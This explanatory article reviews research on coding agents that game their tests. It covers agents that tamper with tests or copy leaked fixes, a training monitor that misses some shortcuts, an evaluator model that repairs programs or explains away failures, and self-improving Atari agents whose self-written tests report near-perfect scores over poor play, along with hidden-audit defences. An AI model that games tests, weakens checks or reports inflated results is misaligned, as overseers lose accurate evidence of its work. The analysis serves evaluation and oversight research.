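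An agent that copies the real fix also passes tests it has never seen. Keeping the deciding tests elsewhere therefore stops the agent from editing them, but not from passing them with a leaked solution.

The researchers suggest that their precautions, such as removing later changes from the project history, reduced the advantage of several shortcuts. The table has no comparison without those precautions, so it cannot confirm this. It also doesn't show that tampering caused the failures, since an agent may be more likely to edit tests when it is already stuck on a hard task. The correlations with success were also weak, at −0.05 for test-oracle tampering and −0.11 for both harness tampering and overfitting, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect negative one.

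Fitting code to weak tests can raise its score even when nobody tampers with the tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports an experiment in which two models wrote fixes for 449 tasks and then refined them against automatically generated tests. Separate tests, withheld from the models, measured whether the fixes worked.

| Model | Stage | Passed generated tests | Of these, failed withheld tests |
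|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First attempt | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After refinement | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | First attempt | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | After refinement | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Refinement gave each model 22 more successful fixes as measured by the generated tests. Claude gained 8 and GPT-4o gained 9 as measured by both sets of tests together, so well under half of the apparent improvement was real.

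### What the monitor counted

Withholding the tests could not stop an agent from finding the real fix, so the Qwen researchers added a monitor to training. It searched the record of each run for suspicious patterns, and a match reduced the model's reward. The table gives the results averaged over three benchmarks. The last row is the sum of the two above it.

| Outcome | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
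|---|---|---|
| Passed without triggering the monitor ("clean resolved") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed but triggered the monitor ("hacked resolved") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The hacked resolved rate fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, but it includes only the shortcuts that the monitor detected. A pass that used a shortcut the monitor missed counted as clean. Training also penalised the same patterns used to measure the result, so the rate could have fallen because the model stopped taking shortcuts or because it switched to ones those patterns did not cover.

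To counter such switching, the researchers had another agent inspect a sample of runs at intervals during training, and they added any new recurring shortcuts to the monitor's list. This makes a complete switch to undetected shortcuts less likely, but it does not measure how many remained. People could estimate that number by checking a random sample of the passes that the monitor had cleared.

The results are also weak evidence about test weakening. The patterns the paper describes concern access to information, such as looking up the original pull request, and do not include loosening tests. The experiment does show that a total pass rate can be misleading. Monitoring lowered the total pass rate by nearly 8 percentage points while raising the clean rate by 20. Without monitoring, the total pass rate could stay high late in training even as the clean rate fell sharply.

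### The case for changing the tests

Results like these led the Qwen researchers to claim that no fixed reward stays effective as a policy improves. In their account, any test captures only part of what people want, and people often cannot state the rest until they see a program get it wrong. A stronger policy can find cases the tests leave out that a weak one may never reach, and training will reinforce whatever passes. Even if the policy doesn't exploit these gaps, it may eventually pass nearly every test, and the tests will then no longer distinguish better versions from worse ones. Someone then has to improve the tests, and the improved tests will also have gaps.

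Tests can also be wrong from the start, and keeping them fixed would then penalise correct work. In one training task, the instruction was just "do-while loop", but the tests also required support for unrelated operators. In another, the expected message contained a spelling mistake, so a program that spelled it correctly would fail.

This is a good argument for being able to revise tests, but the evidence doesn't support a claim as strong as "no fixed reward". The experiments show particular rewards failing on open-ended tasks. A fixed suite might stay adequate indefinitely for something as small as the shop's shipping rule. The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves as required. That rules out a perfect universal test, but it does not show that a given suite gets worse as the policy gets better.

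The argument also leaves open who should revise the tests. The Qwen researchers did it themselves, and one case shows how much they relied on outside evidence. When a model had to write a whole project from a description, they used another model to evaluate the result. At first, the evaluator often read the code without running it. It also sometimes repaired the program before grading it, ran tests already in the project instead of writing its own, or explained away failures.

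The researchers revised the evaluator's instructions several times. After each revision, they measured how often it chose the best of several programs for the same task, as judged by scores on the original projects' tests. Its accuracy rose from 57.9% with the first revision to 67.4% with the fourth. The fifth added more detailed rules, but accuracy fell to 59.6%, so the researchers went back to the fourth.

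## An Atari agent that edits its policy and its tests

A coding task usually comes with some description of correct behaviour, even if the agent misreads it. But an agent writing a program to play a video game knows that the score should be high, not which moves will raise it, so it has to find out by playing.

### Heuristic learning

*Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes *heuristic learning*, in which a coding agent improves a program by running it, studying the results and editing the code. The policy is made of ordinary rules instead of a neural network.

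Weng maintains EnvPool, a collection of simulated environments for AI research, and wanted programs that needed little compute but could play its games well enough to test them. He asked the coding agent Codex to write them. One of the games was Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. When Weng only asked for a strategy, the result was mediocre. He then asked Codex to run full games, keep records, investigate failures and revise the policy. The score rose from 99 to 387, then 507, 839 and 864, the maximum.

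Codex had evidence from game scores, logs, video replays and step-by-step traces. At 387 points, its policy returned the ball reliably but kept sending it along the same path, where it hit no new bricks. Codex inspected the video and the last few dozen steps, found the loop, and added a rule that shifts the paddle's aim when the score stops rising. The stuck version would have passed a test that checked only whether the paddle met the ball.

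Weng then launched 342 runs across 57 Atari games, with nobody reviewing intermediate results. The agent's instructions were to simplify each new best policy and keep the simpler version only if its score had not fallen. Weng used a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference score. With the better of two input types counted for each game, the median score was 0.83, close to two neural-network baselines at 0.80 and 0.98. He warned that a policy can learn to exploit a test that is too narrow.

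Heuristic learning has also worked outside games. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026) had agents write programs that control simulated fluids, for instance to stabilize a flow. These programs matched or beat the best neural-network policy in 10 of 13 environments. The agents could edit the controller but not the simulator or the reward, so, as in the Atari study, their score came from something they could not edit.

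### Ten rounds of edits

In July 2026, Guo and colleagues tested what happens when the agent also controls the tests. Each run starts with a weak policy in policy.py and some initial tests in tests.py. A language model then edits both files in each of ten rounds of self-improvement. The model can see game scores only through tests that it can rewrite.

The tests produce a self-score between 0 and 1, typically the share of checks that passed. The researchers separately measure how well the policy plays by averaging its points over 30 complete games, six for each of five random seeds (numbers that fix a game's random events). The agent never sees these results. The *verifier-deployment gap* is the difference between the self-score and the policy's performance in this hidden evaluation. The two scores use different units, so one can't be subtracted from the other.

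The hidden games also behave slightly differently from those available to the agent. One difference is *sticky actions*, where the game sometimes repeats the player's previous command instead of carrying out the new one. A policy that depends on exact timing may therefore play worse in the hidden evaluation.

The table gives the results for seven models and five games, with no protection against bad edits. Each cell contains the final hidden score, followed by the self-score in brackets. Bold marks hidden scores below those of random play.

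| Model | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders | Ms. Pac-Man | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | 1.7 | 148.0 | 307.3 | 68.4 |
| Human reference | 14.6 | 30.5 | 1,668.7 | 6,951.6 | 42,054.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | **−21.0** (0.91) | 9.0 (0.94) | 310.0 (0.96) | **203.7** (0.97) | 110.0 (0.71) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −16.2 (0.90) | 7.9 (0.91) | 282.3 (0.86) | 1,572.3 (0.81) | 71.3 (0.70) |
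| MiniMax-M2.7 | **−21.0** (0.83) | 5.6 (0.77) | **136.8** (0.92) | 364.4 (0.88) | **0.0** (0.75) |
| Kimi-K2.5 | **−21.0** (0.96) | 5.4 (1.00) | **69.8** (0.92) | 345.3 (0.92) | 80.0 (1.00) |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | **−21.0** (0.92) | **0.0** (0.92) | **0.0** (0.95) | **180.0** (0.93) | **0.0** (0.96) |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | **−21.0** (0.96) | 19.1 (1.00) | 270.0 (0.96) | 550.3 (1.00) | 100.0 (1.00) |
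| GPT-5.5 | **−21.0** (1.00) | 7.4 (1.00) | 271.8 (1.00) | 879.0 (1.00) | **0.0** (1.00) |

All 35 self-scores are at least 0.70, yet 15 of the 35 policies played worse than random. That count slightly overstates the failure. Six of the 15 cases are Pong, where the score is the player's points minus the opponent's and the first to 21 wins. Random play scores −20.7, and the six policies scored −21.0. Four more cases come from Qwen3.6-Plus, which did worse than random at every game. Excluding Pong and that model leaves 24 policies, of which 5 played worse than random.

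The policies that beat random play were mostly poor too, and none of the 35 reached the human reference. Their median is about 0.001 on the scale Weng used. This is only loosely comparable to his 0.83, because his agents could play for up to 20 million frames per run and did not face sticky actions.

The self-scores also didn't indicate which models had done better. Qwen3.6-Plus had an average self-score of 0.94 but scored below random play on every game, while Gemini-3-Flash averaged 0.84 and never scored below random. On Ms. Pac-Man, Gemini had the lowest self-score and the highest hidden score of any model. But each model wrote its own tests, so Gemini's may have been harder. For self-improvement, it matters more whether a model's tests score its better versions above its worse ones.

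### Failure to discover

Guo and colleagues distinguish two ways a run can go wrong. One is *failure to discover*, in which the agent never finds a useful policy, but its tests pass so often that they give it no reason to keep looking.

Pong is the clearest case of a task that a coding agent can program, since Weng reports a rule-based policy that won 21–0. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) also had a language model edit Python policies for Atari games. Using real game scores and records of play as feedback, the model produced a policy with a perfect Pong score in 43 minutes. Its policies also scored 353 on Breakout and 1,200 on Space Invaders.

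The higher scores don't come from real feedback alone, because the researchers gave the model other help. The program received each object's position and speed instead of a raw image, and the starter code already divided the job into steps such as predicting where the ball would go. The written feedback also included hints about what to improve.

In one comparison on Pong, the model's best policy scored 7 when the model received only the rewards from short stretches of play, and 21 when it also received results from full games and advice that depended on the score. The short stretches gave correct scores but, like a narrowed test suite, covered only part of a game.

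The best amount of play to show a model also varies between games. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) compared edits made after a single action with edits made after a longer stretch of play. Longer stretches worked better in four games, including Pong and Breakout, and single actions worked better in four others, including Seaquest. So an agent can end up with a poor policy even when it has a real reward, if the information shown with that reward does not suit the game.

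In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents write programs that compete against programs written by people in a university contest. In all three games used to compare types of feedback, agents did better with detailed replays than when they learned only whether they had won each match. A pass rate that stays near 1.00 is even less informative than a win-or-loss result, because it does not separate good matches from bad ones.

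### Failure to retain

In *failure to retain*, the agent finds a useful policy and later loses it through its own edits. Guo and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V4-Flash playing Breakout. Its hidden score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. The policies passed nearly all of the agent's own tests throughout, so the agent had no sign that its score had first fallen by more than half, or that it was later replacing its best policy with a worse one.

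In a separate comparison on Breakout, the researchers recorded how far four unprotected runs had fallen from their best hidden scores by the end.

| Model | Final score | Points below the run's best | Share of the best score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 | 5.8 | 32% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.9 | 10.0 | 50% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 56% |

The loop accepted every proposal in these runs, so each bad edit became the starting point for the next edit.

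These losses probably overstate how much skill the agents lost. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that the best score in a series of measurements is biased upwards because it partly reflects luck, and recommends measuring the best policy again independently. Averaging over 30 games reduces this bias but does not remove it. Still, luck alone is unlikely to explain why four runs lost between a third and two thirds of their best scores.

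Agents also make bad edits when they have trustworthy feedback. In the programming contest studied by Yang and colleagues, an agent using the model GLM-5.3 raised its program for the game Dorado from rank 41 to rank 2. Along the way, it tried using four heroes at once and using an ability called Sacrifice unconditionally, and these versions fell to ranks 46 and 43. The agent saw the results and restored its best version before trying something else. The benchmark also keeps the highest-scoring version automatically, so a later mistake cannot lower the final result. The damaging edits in the DeepSeek run were no more unusual than these, but the self-tests gave the agent no reason to undo them.

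### Stronger and weaker models

Guo and colleagues conclude that weaker models tend to damage useful strategies, while stronger models are more stable but still misjudge how their policies will perform in the hidden games. The claim about stronger models has better support. GPT-5.5 gave itself a perfect score on all five games but won almost no points at Pong and none at Seaquest. Its tests were no more informative than those of the other models.

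The evidence on stability is mixed. GPT-5.5 lost a larger share of its best Breakout score than DeepSeek-V4-Flash did, but the comparison used only one run per model, so the order could easily change with more runs. MiniMax-M2.7 lost the largest share, though the loss was small in points because its best score was below four.

A study of other tasks suggests that stronger models make better use of real feedback. In *EvoPolicyGym*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) let agents edit policies for 16 environments, such as a simulated car, a walking robot and a maze. The agents received results and records from up to 128 real attempts, and a hidden set of attempts determined which version was kept. GPT-5.5 beat random play in all 16 environments, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did no better than random in four.

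The study's tasks did not include Atari games, and its agents had different tools, so it does not show what GPT-5.5 would have done at Seaquest with real scores. But it makes lack of programming ability a less likely explanation for that zero. Judging by the same study, weaker models would probably still fail to make some discoveries even with honest tests.

### Two rules for self-written tests

Guo and colleagues then tried two rules for making self-written tests more reliable. The *monotone* rule prevents the agent from openly weakening the tests by allowing only edits that strengthen them. The *discriminative* rule requires a candidate to beat a trivial baseline, which guards against empty tests that any program would pass. They compared both rules with a gate based on the agent's own scores and with a hidden audit. They also derived a limit on how reliable any check can be if it uses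 only evidence the agent can see.

The table shows final hidden scores on Breakout, averaged over three runs. The number after ± is half the difference between the best and worst runs' scores.

| Model | No protection | Only stronger tests | Must beat a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 4.5 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 2.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 8.1 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 3.9 ± 1.9 |
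| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 9.3 ± 2.1 | 8.5 ± 6.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 11.7 ± 3.2 | 7.9 ± 1.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 5.4 ± 3.1 |

Each rule scored lower than no protection for four of the six models, although self-scores under the rules stayed between 0.78 and 1.00. Neither rule solves the problem. The monotone rule, for example, stops the agent from weakening its tests but doesn't stop it from narrowing what they cover. Suppose the agent's Breakout tests use only slow balls near the middle of the screen and require the paddle to end up within five pixels of the ball. The rule lets the agent tighten the limit to two pixels because that makes the tests stricter, but they still include no fast balls or bounces off the side walls.

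The monotone rule doesn't catch a shared mistaken assumption either. Suppose the policy and the tests both assume that the paddle should always stay directly below the ball, when it should move to where the ball will land. Adding more tests based on this assumption counts as strengthening the tests, so the rule allows it. The rule can also make the mistake permanent. If the agent later writes a policy that moves the paddle to the landing point, that policy will fail the old tests, which the rule forbids the agent to remove.

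The discriminative rule has a different weakness. If the trivial baseline is, for example, a paddle that never moves, a policy that follows slow balls will beat it on the narrowed tests, and a policy that stays below the ball will beat it on tests that reward staying below the ball. The comparison shows that the tests can distinguish some policies, but not that they can distinguish good play from bad.

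The baseline also does not get stronger as the policy improves. In the DeepSeek run, even the low point of 7.5 was far above the 1.7 that random play scores. An agent could fall from 18.1 to 12.2 and still easily beat a trivial opponent. To catch that loss, the rule would have to compare the candidate with the incumbent, using tests that measure real play.

However, the results don't show that the rules make agents worse. If a rule had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, at least four of six models would score lower with the rule about 34% of the time. In all eight cases where a model scored lower with a rule, the ranges around the two averages overlap. In the only comparison without overlap, Kimi-K2.5 improved from 5.4 to 11.7 when it could only strengthen its tests.

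Much of the apparent harm also comes from one model. Without Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, the average is 7.1 with no protection, 6.8 with the monotone rule and 5.7 with the discriminative rule. It is safer to conclude that neither rule reliably closes the gap than that both are counterproductive.

### How far the averages can be trusted

Doubao's unprotected average of 19.1 is the best Breakout result in the main table, but it depends heavily on one run. Given that average and the half-range of 17.9, the best run scored at least 35.8 and the worst no more than about 7. With different seeds, Doubao might have looked no better than the other models.

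The same problem affects Gemini-3-Flash on Ms. Pac-Man, where it averaged 1,572 with a half-range of 1,652. If that average also comes from three runs, the best run scored at least 3,304 and the worst at most about 470. Guo and colleagues give ranges for repeated runs in the other games but not for Pong, so each Pong result may come from a single run. They also report GPT-5.5's unprotected average on Ms. Pac-Man as 879 in one table and 779 in another.

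None of this undermines the main finding. If self-scores were good guides to performance, 35 combinations of model and game would be very unlikely to produce high self-scores and mostly poor play. The small samples are a bigger problem for ranking models and for estimating the gap between any one model's self-scores and its play.

### Altered games or altered tests?

The hidden evaluation replaced the agent's tests as the source of scores and also changed how the games behaved. If a policy plays well in the ordinary game but badly with sticky actions, its tests may have been accurate for the game they used, and the gap would come from the change in the game rather than from co-adaptation. The paper's main results do not include the final policies' scores in the ordinary games, so they do not separate the two causes.

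Sticky actions can ruin some policies. Machado and colleagues introduced them because an unmodified Atari game always responds to the same commands in the same way, so a program can score well by memorising a sequence of moves. They tested such a program, called the Brute, and a neural-network learner called DQN. With sticky actions, the game repeated the previous command 25% of the time.

| Game | Brute, ordinary | Brute, sticky | DQN, ordinary | DQN, sticky |
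|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |

The Brute's performance fell sharply, while DQN's barely changed. But both programs learned in the same version of the game that researchers used to score them. The result therefore shows that a policy can learn to play well with sticky actions. It doesn't show that a policy trained without sticky actions will play well when they are introduced, as the policies of Guo and colleagues had to.

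An older experiment that Machado and colleagues reproduce comes closer to that situation. Agents that had learned to exploit the unmodified games did much worse under several mild forms of randomness, while agents trained with some randomness held up better. Coding agents can also write memorised policies. One in Weng's batch of runs scored 400 points at Montezuma's Revenge by following a fixed route of 86 movement sequences. Sticky actions would probably have made it fail.

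For Pong, the altered game seems an unlikely explanation on its own. If ς is the chance that the game repeats the previous command at each step, a new command waits on average

ς / (1 − ς)

steps before it takes effect. At the standard setting of 0.25, the average delay is a third of a step. A delay of three steps or more has a chance of 0.25³, or about 1 in 64. A policy that tracked the ball and corrected its paddle at every step should still win some points under those conditions. Six models' policies won practically none.

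The DeepSeek run on Breakout is also hard to explain by the altered game alone, because the same hidden evaluation scored every version. A constant handicap would lower all the scores, but it wouldn't make them fall, recover and fall again. But an edit could still have improved the policy in the ordinary game and worsened it in the altered one, by tuning the paddle's timing more precisely and making it more fragile with sticky actions. Scoring each version in both games would show whether this happened.

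Even if the policy got worse in both, that would not prove that the tests had *co-adapted* with it. Guo and colleagues say that in failure to retain, the tests evolve to share the new policy's mistaken assumptions. But tests that were too easy from the first round and never changed significantly would also have stayed near 1.00 while the policy got better and worse. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could run the tests from the round with the best policy on the final policy. If the final policy failed the old tests but passed the new ones, the tests would have changed in a way that hid the loss. If it passed both, the tests would have been unable to detect the loss all along.

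## Why a fixed external suite reveals what self-written tests hide

An agent's score on its own tests can rise because its policy improved or because the tests changed. A *fixed external suite* is a set of tests that the agent neither writes nor edits and that stays the same in every round. A higher score on this suite can't come from a change in the tests.

### The two parts of a score change

Suppose a policy scores 0.90 on its self-written tests. The agent edits both, and the new policy scores 0.95 on the new tests. Someone then runs the new policy on the old tests, where it scores only 0.70. The rise of 0.05 splits into the policy's change on the old tests and the effect of swapping the tests:

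(0.70 − 0.90) + (0.95 − 0.70) = −0.20 + 0.25 = +0.05

The agent keeps the change because the score rose by 0.05. With a fixed suite, the tests stay the same, so apart from chance, any difference in score comes from the policy.

The size of each part depends on which tests serve as the yardstick. Suppose the old policy scores 0.60 on the new tests.

| | Old tests | New tests |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.90 | 0.60 |
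| New policy | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The new policy scores 0.20 lower than the old one on the old tests and 0.35 higher on the new ones, so each policy outscores the other on the tests that the agent wrote alongside it. Co-adaptation would produce these four scores, but so would a real change in requirements, such as the shop raising its free-shipping threshold to 60.

### Testing against earlier rounds

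Researchers who evolve competing programs met this problem decades ago. If simulated predators evolve alongside simulated prey, a predator's score depends on the prey it currently faces, so a higher catch may mean better predators or slower prey. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, called graphs of such scores over time "effectively meaningless" because the opponents differ from one generation to the next.

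In 1995, Cliff and Miller proposed testing current individuals against ancestral opponents. After a run ends, the researcher tests the best program of each generation against the best opponent from that generation and every earlier one. If the programs have steadily improved, the later ones beat old opponents, and beat the oldest most easily. If they have cycled through the same strategies, a program beats recent opponents but loses to some from several generations back.

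Real results are often harder to read. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 published plots of this kind, of which 8 showed progress, 4 showed none and 10 showed an irregular patchwork. They used rock–paper–scissors to show that either irregular cycling or random drift can produce such a patchwork.

Researchers can test a self-improving agent on its old tests, much as they would test a game-playing agent against old opponents. They save the policy and its tests after every round, then run each policy on the tests from its own round and all earlier rounds. If the final policy fails tests that the round-6 policy passed, the agent has either lost an ability or corrected a bad test. The method needs no outside labels, so it is an easy way to find edits worth checking.

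Running each new policy against earlier suites can't expose an error that the policy and tests have shared since the first round. Suppose the shop's agent misreads "50 or more" at the start, and all of its suites expect a shipping charge on an order of 50. Each faulty policy passes that test in every earlier suite, so the comparison shows no loss. If the agent corrects the rule in round 7, the new policy fails that test in all six earlier suites, and the correction looks like a loss of ability.

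*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) distinguishes historical progress, measured against opponents from the same run's past, from global progress, measured against all possible opponents. Historical progress does not guarantee global progress. Miconi and Channon's *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures* describes a predator and prey experiment by Nolfi and Floreano in which each generation faced all previous champions in one run and only the latest champion in another. The programs from the first run were better at beating their own ancestors, yet in some circumstances they lost to programs from the second. A test suite that keeps every old test may have the same weakness. It helps an agent retain what it has learned, but it provides little evidence about how the agent handles cases that never came up in the run.

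Researchers estimate global progress by using opponents from independent runs. Exchanging tests between an agent's runs would similarly expose mistakes that arose in only one run, but it would miss a misreading that the model makes every time. Catching that kind of mistake requires expected answers from a source other than the model.

### A limit on what the agent's evidence can show

Guo and colleagues state how well any acceptance rule, or *gate*, can do if it uses only evidence that the agent can see. A gate can make two errors. It can reject a candidate that is no worse than the incumbent (a false rejection, with probability α), or accept a candidate that is worse (a false acceptance, with probability β). The two probabilities obey

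α + β ≥ 1 − TV

where TV is the *total variation distance* between the evidence that good candidates produce and the evidence that regressing candidates produce. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two kinds of candidate give to any one observable event. If both kinds produce the same evidence, TV is 0. If some event always occurs with one kind and never with the other, TV is 1.

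A gate accepts a good candidate with probability 1 − α and a regressing one with probability β. Acceptance depends only on the evidence, so these probabilities can differ by at most TV. Therefore 1 − α − β ≤ TV, which rearranges to the bound.

Suppose that 98% of good candidates and 95% of regressing ones pass the agent's own tests, and that the gate's only evidence is whether a candidate passed. The total variation distance (TV) between the two groups' results is then 0.03. A gate that accepts every pass wrongly rejects 2% of good candidates and wrongly accepts 95% of regressing ones, so its error rates sum to 0.97. Accepting every candidate regardless of the tests would give a sum of 1, so the tests hardly help. If an outside check instead passes 90% of good candidates and 20% of regressing ones, the error rates are 0.10 and 0.20, which sum to 0.30.

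The difference matters most when good candidates are rare. If 30% of proposals are good, only about 31% of those that pass the agent's tests are good, almost the same as with no test. Among those that pass the outside check, 66% are good, so about a third of the accepted changes would still be bad.

The bound is a standard result. Lecture notes for UMass' *Applied Information Theory* (2016) call it Le Cam's identity. When the two cases are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2. Guo and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that agents' self-written tests are always uninformative, because some agents' tests may separate good candidates from bad ones quite well. They also caution that it doesn't show that their outside check is the only kind that would work.

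The bound can also make self-written tests look better than they are, because it assumes that the gate makes the best possible use of the evidence. If the choice is only between the faulty policy and the repaired one, the shop's suite with the shared mistake always passes the faulty policy and always fails the repaired one. TV is therefore 1, and the bound allows a gate with no errors, but that gate would have to accept the policy that fails. A gate that accepts the policy that passes gets both decisions wrong, so its error rates sum to 2. Nobody can tell that the results should be reversed without knowing the right answer for an order of 50.

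### A hidden audit

Guo and colleagues built SEAL (Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop), an outside check for their Atari agents. The agent still writes tests and can use them for debugging, but the system chooses which policy to keep based on scores from a hidden set of games. This *audit* is an ordinary scoring program, with no human or language model as judge.

1. The agent submits a new policy and new tests. If they fail basic validity checks, the system rejects them.
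2. The system runs the new tests on the new policy and records the self-score, which has no influence on the decision.
3. The system plays the incumbent and the candidate on the hidden audit games and averages each policy's points.
4. The system accepts the candidate if its audit score is no more than a set *slack* below the incumbent's.
5. After a rejection, the system restores both the incumbent policy and the incumbent tests.
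6. The agent learns only whether the system accepted or rejected its proposal.

With b for the incumbent's audit score and c for the candidate's, the rule in step 4 is

accept if c ≥ b − max(δ, ρ|b|)

where δ is a minimum slack in points and ρ is a fraction of the incumbent's score. Suppose δ is 1 point and ρ is 10%. If the incumbent scores 14, the slack is 1.4, and the system accepts any candidate that scores at least 12.6. The slack lets through changes that make no difference apart from luck, and changes that may only pay off after a later edit.

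It also allows gradual decline. Each candidate is compared with the latest accepted policy, so once a candidate scoring 12.6 is accepted, the next one needs only 11.3. After four acceptances, each just within the slack, the score would be about 9.2, a third below where it started. Comparing candidates with the best version so far would prevent this.

The other features keep the agent from getting around the audit. The system fixes the set of games, so the agent can't choose easy ones, and never shows them to the agent, so it can't tune its policy to them. When the system rejects a policy, it restores the old tests along with the old policy, because the agent may have changed the tests to suit the rejected one.

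### Results with the audit

The table gives average final scores on Breakout over three runs, in the same hidden evaluation as before. The games in that evaluation are separate from the audit games. The *self-test gate* uses the agent's own tests to decide, but restores the incumbent after a rejection as SEAL does. In the last column, SEAL is unchanged except that the agent also sees audit scores after a rejection.

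| Model | No protection | Self-test gate | SEAL | SEAL, scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | Ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
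| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

All six models did better with SEAL than without protection. If SEAL had no effect, this would happen by luck about once in 64 tries. The individual comparisons are less certain, since the ranges around the averages are clearly separate only for Gemini and Kimi. Gemini came close to the human reference score of 30.5, and Doubao's average exceeded it, though Doubao's results varied enormously between runs.

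The agents' self-scores stayed between 0.86 and 1.00 with SEAL, so the audit protected the policies without making the self-scores any more informative.

On three other games, SEAL improved the final score in 9 of 12 comparisons, tied in two and did slightly worse in one. DeepSeek's score rose from 204 to 1,092 in Ms. Pac-Man, and GPT-5.5's rose from 272 to 640 in Space Invaders. Both ties were in Pong, where DeepSeek and MiniMax still lost 21–0; an audit can only select from the policies the agent proposes.

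Revealing the audit scores lowered the average for five models and left the sixth unchanged. Guo and colleagues conclude that confidentiality is an important part of SEAL, but the ranges overlap for every model, and Doubao alone accounts for about 60% of the total difference. Even with the scores revealed, five of the six models did better than with no protection. The evidence for having an outside audit is therefore stronger than the evidence for hiding its scores.

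### How much of the gain comes from rollback?

Unlike the unprotected loop, SEAL uses outside evidence and can return to an earlier version. To separate the effects of the two, Guo and colleagues compared the three methods on Breakout, using four models and giving each method the same number of proposals. The table shows the averages.

| Method | Final score | Points below the run's best | Proposals rejected |
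|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 7.7 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Self-test gate with rollback | 13.9 | 0.5 | 4 |
| SEAL | 15.4 | 0.4 | 6.8 |

SEAL gained 7.7 points over no protection, and the self-test gate gained 6.2, about 80% as much. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from being able to reject and undo a bad edit, even when the decision is based on the agent's own tests. With DeepSeek, the self-test gate scored slightly higher than SEAL, 16.4 to 16.2.

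The larger experiment supports the opposite conclusion. In it, the same four models averaged 7.5 with no protection, 10.1 with the self-test gate and 18.3 with SEAL, so rollback on the agent's own evidence accounts for only about a quarter of the gain. But that experiment did not hold the number of proposals equal, and the equal-budget comparison is a small pilot that reports no ranges across repeated runs. Rollback's share of the gain is therefore still uncertain.

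It is also unclear why the self-test gate helped. The agents' tests may have caught some broken policies, as the bound allows. But any gate that rejects often will reduce losses, because the policy changes less. Comparing the self-test gate with one that rejects the same number of proposals at random would show how much of the improvement comes only from changing the policy less.

### When the audit picks the worse policy

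A fixed suite is still only a sample of the task. Guo and colleagues ran DeepSeek on Breakout with SEAL for longer than the usual ten rounds. The system accepted two early versions. From the first to the second, the audit score rose from 12.7 to 14.2, but the hidden evaluation score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The system then rejected all 19 later candidates, whose audit scores of 5.7 to 8.0 were far below that of the second version. This prevented the repeated losses of the unprotected run, but the hidden evaluation score stayed at 13.8.

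More slack would not have kept the system from accepting the worse policy, because that policy scored higher on the audit games. Keeping the suite fixed also made the mistake hard to undo. If the agent had resubmitted its better policy, the system would have compared its score of 12.7 with the incumbent's 14.2 and rejected it unless the slack was at least 1.5 points.

A larger audit would rank policies more reliably, but only for the kinds of cases it contains. For example, adding more orders of 10 and 200 would never expose the shop's error at 50.

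### Suites that grow old

A fixed suite can also become less useful over time. The shop's suite would be out of date as soon as the threshold rose to 60, and a suite can become too easy, as the Qwen researchers warned. Once good and regressing candidates both pass every case, they produce identical evidence, so TV is zero and any gate's errors sum to at least 1, as if it had no tests.

Fresh cases don't solve this if they never get harder. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* discusses randomly generated opponents, which directly reward general skill because they are always new. But they don't improve over the generations, so programs trained against them never learn to beat strong opponents. An earlier study found that these programs performed considerably worse than programs trained against an archive of selected opponents.

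### Leakage through repeated use

Each time an edit is kept or rejected based on a suite's results, the agent learns something about the suite. Its later proposals can then fit the suite's particular cases, even if the agent never sees those cases. *RRSI* (2026), which studies agents that revise the software around a language model, adds that such a search can add complexity that raises the score without improving the agent.

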